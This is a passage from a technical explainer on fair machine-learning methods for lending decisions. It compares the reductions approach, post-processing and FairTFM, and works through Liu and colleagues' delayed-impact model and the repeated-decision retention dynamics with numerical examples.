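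The theorems also assume that the bank drew its past applicants independently. Suppose the 400 people in group A came through 20 car dealers, 20 from each, and that customers' decisions within a dealer have a correlation of 0.1. The sample then carries about as much information as 138 independent applicants, and the standard error is 3.9 points instead of the 2.3 calculated by ignoring the dealers.

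Finally, new applicants must come from the same population as the old ones. A bank that trains only on people it accepted has data on borrowers, who may differ from applicants as a whole. The population can also change after training, sometimes because of the bank's own loans.

### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on four data sets.

| Data | People | Prediction | Groups |
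|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender, or gender combined with race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" reports experiments with logistic regressions and boosted trees, trained on a random three-quarters of each data set and tested on the rest. It compares the reduction, at tolerances from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. For demographic parity, it also includes two methods that alter the training data. Reweighting changes how much each example counts, and relabelling changes the labels of examples near the decision boundary.

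Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though accuracy fell more on the Dutch data. The reduction matched or beat the other methods, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting often left large gaps, and another method often beat relabelling on both accuracy and fairness. Post-processing removed the gaps almost completely, but its error rate was sometimes higher than the reduction's at a similar level of fairness. Grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but its results on the test data were very close to the main algorithm's.

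These results support the theory better than one would expect from the theorems' numerical bounds, since the reduction's fairness gaps stayed small on people it had not trained on. They are weaker evidence that the reduction is better than post-processing, because the reduction could trade some fairness for accuracy at many settings, while post-processing always aimed for exact equality.

### Comparing methods at the same tolerance

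Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many comparisons of fairness methods are distorted because the methods start from different base models or satisfy the constraint to different degrees. Suppose one method produces a lending rule with 81% accuracy and a 3-point gap between groups, while post-processing another model gives 79% accuracy and no gap. The first rule may be more accurate only because its constraint is looser or because it started from a better model. If it uses boosted trees and the other uses logistic regression, the 2-point difference in accuracy may come entirely from the choice of model.

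To correct the first error, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear programme that finds the best group thresholds for any chosen tolerance. The bank usually has to make random decisions in all but one group to achieve exact equality. In one of their examples, however, a tolerance of 5 points removed any need for randomness.

They correct the second error with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained under a constraint and choose new thresholds for each group without the constraint, to see how accurate its scores could be. This lets them compare the constrained model with an ordinary one on equal terms. They then select the model with the most accurate unprocessed decisions and post-process it to every level of fairness.

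Their main experiments used five census tasks, such as predicting income, employment or health insurance, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people in each. They combined learners with fairness methods, including the reduction, grid search and FairGBM, and trained each of the 20 combinations with 50 settings. The constraint was equalised odds across four racial groups. They trained 11,000 models in total, including those for smaller experiments and one on medical survey data.

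On every task, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within 95% confidence intervals. The reduction method and FairGBM did best among the fairness methods, but the reduction method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. The result favoured a post-processing method that Hardt had co-invented, but Cruz had also co-invented FairGBM, a competing method.

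On three of the five tasks, however, the most accurate model came from training with a fairness method. In two cases the method removed correlations between the features and race before training, and in the third it was the reduction's grid search. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by producing better scores. A bank should therefore include fairness methods in its search for an accurate model, even if it plans to set the thresholds afterwards.

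The result also agrees with Hardt and colleagues' theorem that post-processing is close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on large tables of census data. Other researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing does much worse, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. They did not test images or text, and a lender with a few thousand applicants might have much less accurate scores.

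### When the bank cannot use the protected attribute

Post-processing needs each applicant's group at decision time, however accurate the model is. The reduction does not, which Agarwal and colleagues count as a main advantage. They did not measure this advantage in their experiments, because they gave every method the group attribute at decision time to keep the comparison equal.

Narrowing a gap without using the attribute can require changing more decisions. Suppose a bank wants to narrow the gap in approval rates between 100 applicants in group A and 200 in group B by 6 percentage points. If it can see the groups, it makes 6 more loans in group A. If it can't, it might lend to more people in a ZIP code where 60% of applicants belong to group A. Of every 10 extra loans there, 6 go to group A and raise its rate by 6 points, while 4 go to group B and raise its rate by 2. This narrows the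 gap by only 4 points, so the bank has to make 15 extra loans to narrow it by 6.

Cruz and Hardt's result therefore answers the question only for banks that can use group thresholds, and the rest have to compare the reduction with other methods that work without the attribute.

### Tests against a fair foundation model

One such alternative, FairTFM, appeared in August 2026 in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026). It is a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network already trained on a large number of tables. The bank gives it data on past applicants and their outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new applicants without further training. Kenfack and colleagues trained it to ignore whichever column the user marks as the protected attribute. During training, one part of the network learns to predict this attribute, and the rest learns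 to make it harder to predict. FairTFM needs this attribute for past applicants but not for new ones.

On Alabama census income data, FairTFM did at least as well as the reduction on equalised odds and equal opportunity between men and women, but the reduction did better on both measures between age groups. Kenfack and colleagues then applied the reduction to boosted trees on 12 other tasks, including credit risk and hospital readmission. The table shows average results on test data.

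| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 78.0% | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| Reduction, demographic parity | 77.7% | 6.2 points | 7.5 points |
| Reduction, equalised odds | 77.8% | 8.4 points | 8.3 points |
| FairTFM, weak setting | 75.2% | 4.9 points | 5.6 points |
| FairTFM, medium setting | 73.4% | 2.1 points | 2.5 points |
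| FairTFM, strong setting | 70.8% | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |

FairTFM has smaller gaps but is less accurate, so neither method is better on both measures. Its small gaps may come partly from giving nearly everyone the same decision.

Kenfack and colleagues raised the reduction's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.90, yet the gap in selection rates stayed between 6.2 and 7.2 points. If the constraint had actually allowed a gap of 90 points, the model would have been unconstrained, with a gap of about 10. They probably changed `eps`, which now sets only the cap on the multipliers, and left the constraint's own bound at 0.01. If so, the table compares several settings of FairTFM with one setting of the reduction.

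With `eps` and the bound both at 0.01, a run that converged would leave two groups at most about 4 points apart on the training data, but the average gap on the test data was 6.8 points. Boosted trees can fit a small data set almost perfectly, which may explain why the equalised-odds constraint did so little. A model that makes no mistakes on its training data accepts all repayers and no defaulters in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly. The reduction then has nothing to correct, even if the model makes very unequal mistakes on new people.

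Kenfack and colleagues also report that the reduction lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.80 to about 0.70. The area measures how often a model gives a random person with a positive outcome a higher score than a random person with a negative one. The reduction combines yes-or-no decisions, so it gives many people the same score and cannot rank them finely. The drop matters much less to a lender that only needs a decision than to one that wants to rank applicants.

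### Training on private synthetic data

A bank that does not want to share real customer records with the people who build its models can instead generate artificial records with similar statistics. It adds enough noise that no single customer has much effect on the result, a guarantee called differential privacy. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, trained models on such records and tested them on real people's records. They used census incomes, COMPAS and simulated data, with 12 levels of privacy, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

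On synthetic data, the reduction made the gaps somewhat smaller than unconstrained training did, with little loss of accuracy. But the gaps were generally larger than when the same method was trained on real data. Grid search had almost no effect. Post-processing did better than the two reduction methods in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons, on a score that weighted predictive quality and fairness equally.

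Post-processing had an advantage in the main experiment because its adjustments were chosen using real records. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the test with private calibration data and reached the same conclusion. Tuning the reduction did not change the ranking either. However, they used AIF360, whose version of the reduction removes the protected attribute from the features by default. The reduction may therefore have lacked information that post-processing had at decision time.

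### The same rule in another place or year

The reduction's guarantee does not apply when a bank uses its rule on a different population from the one the rule was trained on, even if the bank's lending decisions did not cause the difference. For example, the bank might train on synthetic records and lend to real people, open a branch in another state, or keep using an old rule during a recession.

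Which constraint fails depends on what has changed. Suppose a rule accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, and half of each group's applicants would repay. It accepts 50% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds. Then a factory closes in an area where many members of group A live, and only 30% of the group's applicants would now repay. If the rule still accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, it still satisfies equalised odds. But it now accepts only 38% of group A, so it fails demographic parity by 12 percentage points.

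Selection rates can also stay equal while equal opportunity fails. This can happen if applicants in a second state have the same features as those in the first, but people in group A with short credit histories repay much more often. The rule uses only the features, so its selection rates stay equal, but it now rejects many more applicants in group A who would repay.

Kenfack and colleagues chose eight US states for their census experiments because an earlier study of the same data had reported different levels of bias across states. Fairness training might help models handle changes in population. Cruz and Hardt cite work that links common fairness constraints to methods for making models robust to such changes.

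In the tests on synthetic data, the extra gaps among real people came from noise in the artificial records, since no model had yet made a decision about anyone. An ordinary move to another state might cause a smaller or larger mismatch.

A bank can look for such changes by measuring the gap regularly. Narla tested a monitor that adds up each new gap's excess over 11 percentage points and raises an alarm when the total passes 10 points. In a simulated shift, the gap moved 60% of the way back to its value before post-processing. For five models whose gaps had started below 10 points, the monitor raised an alarm seven or eight measurements after the shift began. It missed the shift in another model, whose gap rose from 1 point to about 13, because the total excess had not yet passed 10 points. Narla chose the size of these shifts and observed no real ones, so the test measures how quickly the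 monitor reacts but not how often lending rules drift.

The bank can run such a monitor for demographic parity using only its new applicants' groups and its decisions on their applications. For equalised odds, it also has to wait until borrowers have repaid or defaulted, which can take years.

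## Working out the delayed effect of a constrained lending rule

A bank learns who has repaid only after its loans have changed borrowers' credit scores. Liu and colleagues show how to calculate that change in advance for a single round, in which the bank lends once and borrowers then repay or default. The bank needs to know how many people in each group have each score, how likely those people are to repay, and how many points a repayment adds and a default removes. It can then work out its most profitable rule under each fairness constraint and how that rule would change each group's mean score.

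### The one-round model

Everyone has a score x, and a person with that score repays a loan with probability q(x), whichever group they belong to. A loan has an expected profit for the bank, u(x), and an expected effect on the borrower's score, Δ(x). In the example used here, the bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 units on a default. A repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default removes 150:

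u(x) = q(x) − 4 × (1 − q(x)) = 5q(x) − 4

Δ(x) = 75 × q(x) − 150 × (1 − q(x)) = 225q(x) − 150

Refusing a loan earns the lender no profit and leaves the applicant's score unchanged. The table applies the two formulas to an invented population with only five possible scores.

| Chance of repayment | Share of group A | Share of group B | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in borrower's score |
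|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50% | +0.75 | +63.75 |
| 85% | 10% | 20% | +0.25 | +41.25 |
| 70% | 15% | 10% | −0.50 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | −1.50 | −37.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | −2.50 | −82.5 |

The change in group A's mean score, written Δμ_A, is an average over everyone in the group, including the people the bank refuses:

Δμ_A = Σₓ (share of group A with score x) × (fraction of them accepted) × Δ(x)

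Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends only in the top two rows, where it expects a profit. It accepts 15% of group A and 70% of group B. Group A's mean rises by 0.05 × 63.75 + 0.10 × 41.25 = 7.3 points, and group B's rises by 40.1.

The bank accepts the highest scores first. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any given selection rate, this maximizes both the bank's profit and the group's mean score. Accepting the top-scoring 30% of group A would raise the group's mean by 8.4 points, while accepting the same number of people at random would lower it by 9.4.

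### The outcome curve

Because the bank lends from the top down, its selection rate in a group determines who gets a loan, and so determines the change in the group's mean. The outcome curve is the graph of that change against the selection rate. These are some points on group A's curve:

| Selection rate in group A | Change in mean score | |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | |
| 15% | +7.3 | Unconstrained rule |
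| 30% | +8.4 | Best rate for group A |
| 33% | +7.3 | Same result as the unconstrained rule |
| 52.5% | 0 | Harm threshold |
| 70% | −6.6 | |
| 100% | −31.3 | |

The curve is concave, which means that its slope never increases as the selection rate rises. This requires only that Δ(x) never falls as the score rises, because the slope at any point is Δ(x) for the next person the bank would accept. In group A, the first 5% of people gain 63.75 points each on average, the next 10% gain 41.25, and the next 15% gain 7.5. After that, each new borrower loses points on average. The curve therefore has one peak, or one flat top, and never rises again once it starts to fall.

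Liu and colleagues define two kinds of harm on this curve. A rule causes active harm if it lowers the group's mean score, which happens to group A at any rate above the harm threshold of 52.5%. A rule causes relative harm if the group does worse than under the unconstrained rule, which happens to group A at rates below 15% or above 33%. Between 33% and 52.5%, group A's mean score still rises, but by less than it would without the constraint.

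Group B has no harm threshold, because the group's mean would rise by 28.9 points even if the bank lent to everyone in it. A selection rate that suits group B can therefore be far too high for group A.

### When the unconstrained rule does no active harm

The bank breaks even on a loan when the chance of repayment is 80%, because 5 × 0.8 − 4 = 0. The borrower's expected change in score is zero when that chance is two-thirds. A bank that lends only above 80% therefore makes only loans that raise the borrower's expected score, so the total expected change across borrowers cannot be negative.

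Liu and colleagues prove this for any case in which every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. With fixed gains and losses, this means that the bank's ratio of loss to profit (4 here) is higher than the borrower's ratio of points lost to points gained (2 here). The assumption is reasonable for ordinary lending, since a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays.

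Some lenders can lower a group's mean score even without a fairness constraint. Suppose a lender charges very high interest or can seize collateral, so that a default costs it only 0.9 times what a repayment earns. It then breaks even at a repayment probability of about 47% and lends to 70% of group A, and the group's mean score falls by 6.6 points.

A bank can also lose the guarantee because of how it trains its model. A classifier that minimises the plain error rate, as in the reduction, accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. But a loan lowers the expected score of someone with a 55% or 60% chance, because a default removes twice as many points as a repayment adds.

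The result also depends on how many points a repayment adds to the borrower's score. If it added only 37.5, the borrower's break-even would rise to 80%, the same as the bank's. With any smaller gain, the bank would make some profitable loans that lowered the borrower's expected score. The 75-point gain is an assumption, and there is some reason to doubt that borrowing raises scores that much. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product on Credit Scores* reports that a Missouri credit union's credit-building loans had no average effect on the scores of people who already had one. That average can include people who missed payments, so it does not isolate the gain from repaying.

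### How demographic parity leads to over-lending

Under demographic parity, the bank has to choose one selection rate for both groups. It raises this common rate for as long as the next loans are profitable overall, which is while

p_A × u_A + p_B × u_B > 0

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population, and u_A and u_B are the expected profits on the next person in each group.

Suppose 180 of 1,000 applicants belong to group A, and the bank is considering raising the common rate from 50% to 70%. It would make 36 more loans in group A, each with an expected loss of 1.5 units, for a total loss of 54. It would also make 164 more loans in group B, each with an expected profit of 0.25, for a total profit of 41. The increase would lose 13 units overall, so the bank stays at 50%.

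If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group A, the same increase adds 20 loans in group A, which lose 30 units, and 180 in group B, which earn 45. So the bank goes up to 70%, and stops there because the next applicants in group B are unprofitable as well.

| Rule | Group A is 18% of the population | Group A is 10% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Accepts 15% of A, mean +7.3 | Accepts 15% of A, mean +7.3 |
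| Demographic parity | Accepts 50% of A, mean +0.9 | Accepts 70% of A, mean −6.6 |
| Equal opportunity | Accepts 45.5% of A, mean +2.6 | Accepts 68% of A, mean −5.8 |

At 18%, both constraints do relative harm to group A, and at 10% both do active harm. Demographic parity at 18% leaves both groups with lower scores than they would have had without the constraint. Group B's selection rate falls from 70% to 50%, and its mean gain falls from 40.1 points to 31.9. At 10%, the bank leaves group B's loans unchanged and meets the constraint by lending more to group A.

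Group A's size matters because the bank can close the gap from either side. Cutting loans to group B gives up profit on many people when group B is large, while adding bad loans in group A costs little when group A is small. The smaller group A is, the closer the common rate moves to the one that is most profitable in group B. In this population, the results under demographic parity are:

| Group A's share of the population | Common selection rate | Change in group A's mean |
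|---|---|---|
| Below 14.3% | 70% | −6.6 |
| 14.3% to 33.3% | 50% | +0.9 |
| 33.3% to 60% | 30% | +8.4 |
| Above 60% | 15% | +7.3 |

If group A is 40% of the population, demographic parity gives it the best result it could have. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever the bank's unconstrained rate in group B is above group A's harm threshold, demographic parity does active harm to group A if group A's share of the population is below some level.

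Demographic parity does not require any of these rates. A bank that accepted 30% of each group would satisfy it and would raise group A's mean by 8.4 points, whatever the group's size. The bank chooses 50% or 70% because those rates are more profitable. In the reduction, the same pressure can flip the labels of group A's defaulters, so that the learner treats lending to them as correct.

A looser constraint can be better for group A than an exact one. Suppose group A is 18% of the population and the bank may leave a gap of 20 percentage points. The bank's cheapest way to narrow the original gap of 55 points is to lend first to people in group A with a 70% chance of repaying, then cut loans to people in group B with an 85% chance. That brings the selection rates to 30% for group A and 50% for group B, which meets the limit and leaves group A at its best rate. Only a tighter limit would make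 the bank lend to people in group A with a 50% chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues also study a soft version of the constraint, in which the bank pays a penalty for the gap. They show that as the penalty grows, group A's selection rate moves in one direction, from the unconstrained rate to the fully constrained one. Group A's best rate may lie between the two.

### Equal opportunity can lend too much or too little

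In this population, the bank lends to 59.7% of group B's repayers when it accepts 50% of the group. To satisfy equal opportunity, it has to lend to the same share of group A's repayers, which takes a selection rate of 45.5%. This rate is lower than 50% because the bank starts with the people who are most likely to repay, and in group A their chances of repaying are further above those of the rest of the group.

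The bank calculates as it does for demographic parity, but compares the cost of lending to one more percentage point of each group's repayers. When group A is 10% of the population, the bank's best choice is to lend to 81.1% of the repayers in each group. To do this, it must lend to 68% of group A, which is well above the harm threshold.

Equal opportunity is slightly safer for group A here because it requires slightly fewer loans. If the group's share of the population is between 12.9% and 14.3%, demographic parity lowers its mean score by 6.6 points and equal opportunity raises it by 2.6. Liu and colleagues prove that there is a range of population shares in which demographic parity causes active harm and equal opportunity causes improvement, provided the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that group A's are all lower by a fixed amount. They also assume that the chance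 of repayment rises linearly with the score, and that lending to everyone in group A with an above-average score for the group would raise its mean.

They found other populations in which demographic parity helps and equal opportunity harms, so neither constraint is always better for the disadvantaged group.

Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to group A than it would have without a constraint. This happens when scores within group A are very unequal. Take a different population:

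| Chance of repayment | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 85% |
| 70% | 0% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% |

The unconstrained bank accepts everyone in the first row, which is 80% of group A and 85% of group B. Group A has the lower selection rate but the higher true positive rate. Few of the people the bank refuses in group A would have repaid, so it accepts 92.7% of the group's repayers. In group B, most of the people it refuses would have repaid, so it accepts only 88.5% of the repayers.

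To equalise these two figures, the bank can make unprofitable loans in group B or refuse profitable ones in group A. If group A is 18% of the population, refusing loans costs less, so the bank cuts group A's selection rate from 80% to 76.4%, and the group's mean gain falls from 51 points to 48.7. The constraint therefore causes relative harm to the lower-scoring group it was meant to protect. Liu and colleagues build a similar example with a six-point score. Demographic parity cannot have this effect if the bank would accept a smaller share of group A than of group B without the constraint, because the common rate is then never below group A's unconstrained rate.

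### The simulation on credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues applied the model to real credit scores from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). For that report, the Board's staff linked credit records to demographic information held by the Social Security Administration. The sample covers 301,536 anonymous people, with scores from June 2003 and an update in December 2004.

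Liu and colleagues compared Black people with white non-Hispanic people and set their population shares at 18% and 82%. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. They estimated the chance of repayment at each score separately for the two groups. As in the worked example, a repayment added 75 points and a default subtracted 150. They compared a bank that lost 4 units on a default for each unit it earned on a repayment with a bank that lost 10.

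At a ratio of 4, demographic parity did active harm to the Black group by lowering its mean score. Equal opportunity did no active harm, and its result for the group was close to that of the unconstrained rule. At a ratio of 10, neither constraint did active harm.

The example population helps explain the difference. With a loss-to-profit ratio of 10, the bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 91%, so without a constraint it accepts only 5% of group A and 50% of group B. Group A's mean rises by 3.2 points. A common acceptance rate would be no higher than group B's 50%, which is below group A's harm threshold of 52.5%, so it cannot do active harm to group A, however small the group is.

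Demographic parity helps group A. If group A is 18% of the population, the bank accepts 15% of each group and group A's mean rises by 7.3 points. If group A is 10% of the population, the bank accepts 30% of each group and group A's mean rises by 8.4 points, so here group A does better when its share of the population is smaller. But group B gains less under the constraint. When group A is 18% of the population, group B's selection rate falls from 50% to 15% and its mean gain falls from 31.9 points to 9.6.

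The scores and repayment records in the simulation are real, but the bank's profits and the changes in score are assumed, and no lender tried the rules. The population shares are also open to question. Liu and colleagues took the Black group's share, 18%, from national demographic data, but *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (de Almeida Valdrighi, Valera and Medeiros Raimundo, 2026) reports that Black people make up 12% of the two groups in the credit data. In the worked population, moving from 18% to 12% turns a small gain for group A into active harm under either constraint. In the 2003 data, a smaller share could raise the Black group's selection rate under demographic parity but not lower it, so the harm at a ratio of 4 would be at least as large.

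### What a refusal costs

The model assumes that a refusal does not harm the applicant, which makes lending less look better than it may be. Liu and colleagues show how to drop this assumption by replacing Δ(x) with the effect of a loan minus the effect of a refusal, then shifting the whole outcome curve down by the average harm of refusing everyone.

In their own simulations, de Almeida Valdrighi and colleagues take 50 points off the score of each refused applicant. Applied to the worked population, this reverses the ranking of the rules:

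| Rule | Change in group A's mean, refusal costs nothing | Change in group A's mean, refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, accepts 15% | +7.3 | −35.2 |
| Demographic parity, accepts 50% | +0.9 | −24.1 |
| Demographic parity, accepts 70% | −6.6 | −21.6 |

Every rule now does active harm, including the unconstrained one, and group A does best under the rule that lends the most. A person with a 50% chance of repaying still loses an average of 37.5 points if they get a loan, but they would lose 50 if they were refused.

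A penalty smaller than 50 points is enough to reverse the ranking. Demographic parity becomes better for group A than no constraint once a refusal lowers a score by about 18 points at a 50% selection rate, or about 25 points at a 70% selection rate. A real refusal affects a credit score much less than a default does, so the original ranking probably holds for credit scores.

But being refused a loan can harm people in ways that their credit scores don't measure. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, describe a bank that lends only to wealthy people. Its decisions are very accurate, since wealthy borrowers can repay from other income even if their investment fails. People from poorer families never get a loan to invest, and a fairness measure based on the bank's errors does not capture this harm.

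Liu and colleagues reply that in their model this harm appears as a growing gap between the groups. Under the unconstrained rule in the worked population, group B gains 40.1 points and group A gains 7.3, so the gap widens by 32.8 points. Demographic parity does little to stop this, as the gap still widens by 30.9 points when group A is 18% of the population and by 46.7 points when it is 10%.

### What the mean leaves out

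Liu and colleagues track only a group's mean score and leave variance and individual outcomes to later work. The mean can barely change even when many individual scores change a lot. When the bank accepts 50% of group A, the mean rises by only 0.9 points, but out of every 100 people in the group, about 34 repay and gain 75 points, 16 default and lose 150, and 50 get no loan. Under the unconstrained rule, about 13 repay and 2 default.

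Demographic parity is therefore the better rule if we judge by the number of people who gain, and the unconstrained rule is better if we judge by the number of defaults. Judging by the mean assumes that one default does as much harm as two repayments do good. This may be wrong for a borrower who can't get credit for years after defaulting.

People who never get a loan are also easy to miss in a group average. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a lender that learned its rule over many rounds. When they trained it to equalise true positive rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, although the lender met its fairness criterion early. In their simulator, a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so never getting a loan looks worse there than it would in Liu and colleagues' model.

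### When the bank underestimates a group

So far the bank has known everyone's true chance of repayment. If it underestimates group A's chances, fairness constraints compare better with unconstrained lending. Liu and colleagues prove that the bank then accepts fewer members of group A than it would with accurate scores, both without a constraint and under demographic parity. The same holds under equal opportunity if the bank also underestimates the group's true positive rate. As a result, a wider range of higher acceptance rates would leave the group better off than the unconstrained rate does.

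Suppose that the bank places everyone in group A one row too low in the first table, apart from the people who are already in the top row. The people it expects to repay with a chance of 50% actually have a chance of 70%, and so on. The bank's decisions are the same as before, because it doesn't know about the mistake, but their effects are different:

| Rule | Change in group A's mean, scores correct | Change in group A's mean, scores one row too low |
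|---|---|---|
| No constraint, accepts 15% | +7.3 | +9.6 |
| Demographic parity, accepts 50% | +0.9 | +17.3 |
| Demographic parity, accepts 70% | −6.6 | +18.8 |

A selection rate of 70%, which caused active harm when the scores were correct, is now the best possible rate for group A. No selection rate causes active harm any more, since even lending to everyone in the group would raise its mean score by 7.5 points.

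This is a good argument for a constraint if there is reason to think that a bank underestimates a group. But the evidence mostly suggests that credit scores overestimate how likely Black borrowers in the United States are to repay. The Federal Reserve found that in the 2003 sample, Black people had more serious delinquencies on average than people of other groups with similar scores. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in more recent data, after linking credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years.

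Over-lending is worse when the bank overestimates a group's likelihood of repaying. If everyone in group A were 5 percentage points less likely to repay than the bank believed, demographic parity at a 50% selection rate would lower the group's mean score by 4.7 points instead of raising it by 0.9. Liu and colleagues' simulation on the 2003 scores already allows for such a difference because it uses each group's own repayment rates.

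Bakker and colleagues also found that reliable Black borrowers receive lower scores on average than equally reliable white borrowers. Among people with no delinquencies in the following four years, the average gap was 71 points. Even among people with no late payments at all between 1997 and 2020, it was 13 points.

The two findings are compatible, because a group with more defaults overall also has more of its reliable members at low scores, where a lender cannot tell them apart from people who will default. Only the first finding matters for the group's mean score, because a bank that lowers its threshold lends to everyone at the next score down, and the effect on the group depends on how many of them repay. The second finding is a reason to look for better information about people with low scores, so that the bank can identify those who would repay.

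Neither finding settles the matter for a particular loan. Bakker and colleagues count missed payments on any debt, including credit cards and student loans, and a bank may have information about an applicant beyond the credit score. Bakker and colleagues also cite Blattner and Nelson, who argue that credit scores are not biased in this way for home-loan borrowers whom lenders were only just willing to accept, who are the borrowers a change in the threshold would affect.

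### The bank's losses after scores have moved

Changes in scores also affect the bank, because many of the same people will apply again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that Liu and colleagues' model fits easily into the study of performative prediction, which deals with models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. De Almeida Valdrighi and colleagues take that approach. They apply the same lending rule again to the scores that result from its first round of decisions, and ask whether a fairer rule can leave the lender better off by the second round.

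A lender can increase its total profit over repeated rounds by lending to people slightly below its break-even score. A person exactly at break-even brings no expected profit or loss in the first round. If they repay, their score rises and they come back as a profitable customer. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. For people just below break-even, the expected first-round loss is very small, and later profit can outweigh it.

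Borrowers can gain from loans that lose the bank money. In the example population, people with a 70% chance of repaying are below the bank's break-even of 80% but above the borrower's break-even of two-thirds. On average, a loan to one of them costs the bank half a unit and raises the borrower's score by 7.5 points.

De Almeida Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the 2003 data with a fairness criterion that aims to lower the refusal rate of whichever group has the higher one, without ever requiring the lender to refuse more people in the other group. The lender's most profitable threshold for Black applicants in the first round was a score of about 655. When a repayment added 75 points, any threshold between there and about 580 was a poor choice, because a fairer one served both sides at least as well after scores had moved, and one of them better. The lower end of that range was about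 620 when a repayment added 37.5 points, and about 550 when it added 150.

The result was different when the lender tried to narrow the gap in refusal rates, which is the aim of demographic parity. The lender then also raised its threshold for white applicants, at one point from about 600 to 700. In the simulation, where a default cost 5 times what a repayment earned, the business lost with white applicants, the larger group, outweighed the gains from Black applicants. The lender's later loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

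A lender's loss can fall while its borrowers become worse off. De Almeida Valdrighi and colleagues also tried an extreme case in which repayment adds nothing to a score and a default removes 150 points. Giving more weight to fairness never reduced the lender's loss in money, but a small weight did reduce the number of wrong decisions, even though Black applicants became less likely to repay on average. Some of the newly accepted people had defaulted, and their lower scores made them easy to refuse correctly in the second round. The reduction method also minimises the number of wrong decisions, so a bank that used it could find a lower error rate a year later because some of its borrowers had defaulted.

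## Repeated decisions: when static constraints harm and when they help

The one-round model ends when borrowers repay or default, but a bank lends year after year. Some applicants give up and don't come back. Others put more or less effort into becoming creditworthy. The bank also retrains its model on data produced by its earlier decisions. Because of these feedback loops, a constraint that does no harm in one round can harm a group over many rounds, and one that harms a group at first can help it later.

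### Applicants who stop applying

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a simple model of who keeps applying:

applicants next year = applicants this year × share who stay + new arrivals

A group's size settles at the number of people who join each year divided by the share who leave each year. Suppose 100 new people from each group apply every year, and the share who leave equals the bank's error rate for that group. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 1,000 applicants, and a group with a 20% error rate settles at 500.

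The error rates depend in turn on the group sizes, because training minimises the average error and a larger group counts for more. Suppose a fairness constraint leaves the bank a range of rules, with the best one for group A at one end and the best one for group B at the other. A group's error rate is 5% under its own best rule and 45% under the other group's, and it rises with the square of the distance between them. The most accurate compromise then gives these error rates:

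error in group A = 5% + 40% × (group B's share of applicants)²

error in group B = 5% + 40% × (group A's share of applicants)²

If the groups are equal in size, each has an error rate of 15% and settles at 667 applicants. But this balance is unstable. If group A shrinks slightly, the next model is slightly worse for its members, so more of them leave. The difference in size grows by about 5% a year at first. Eventually, group A has 293 applicants and an error rate of 34%, and group B has 1,707 applicants and an error rate of 6%. Meanwhile, the bank's average error, its usual measure of quality, falls from 15% to 10%.

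Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, study the same loop under fairness constraints. They prove that if a growing group gets better decisions at the other's expense, a group whose share starts to fall will keep shrinking as a share of the total. This can happen with one threshold for everyone, with demographic parity or with equal false positive rates, because none of these equalises the errors that drive people away. In their simulations, one group came to dominate even in some cases where the other had more new arrivals. Only a constraint on the error rates kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals. In the example above, that constraint would keep both groups at 667.

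The result depends on why people leave. Zhang and colleagues note that loan applicants may leave because the bank refused them, whether or not the refusal was correct. Equal selection rates then lead to equal departure rates. Suppose half of all refused applicants give up. The original lending rule accepts 50% of group A and 70% of group B, so 25% of group A and 15% of group B leave each year, and the groups settle at 400 and 667. With a common selection rate of 60%, both settle at 500. Demographic parity therefore protects group A in this version of the model, although it did not in the first.

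Hashimoto and colleagues show that a model can start out fair and still set off the loop. They simulated two groups with the same number of arrivals and a classifier that was accurate for both. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and after 500 rounds of retraining it had almost disappeared. Their analysis shows that this instability arises only when a small change in group sizes has a large enough effect on the error rates. In the example above, the wrong rule adds 40 points to a group's error rate. If it added less than 20, the equal balance would be stable. The loop is therefore most dangerous where the groups need very different rules.

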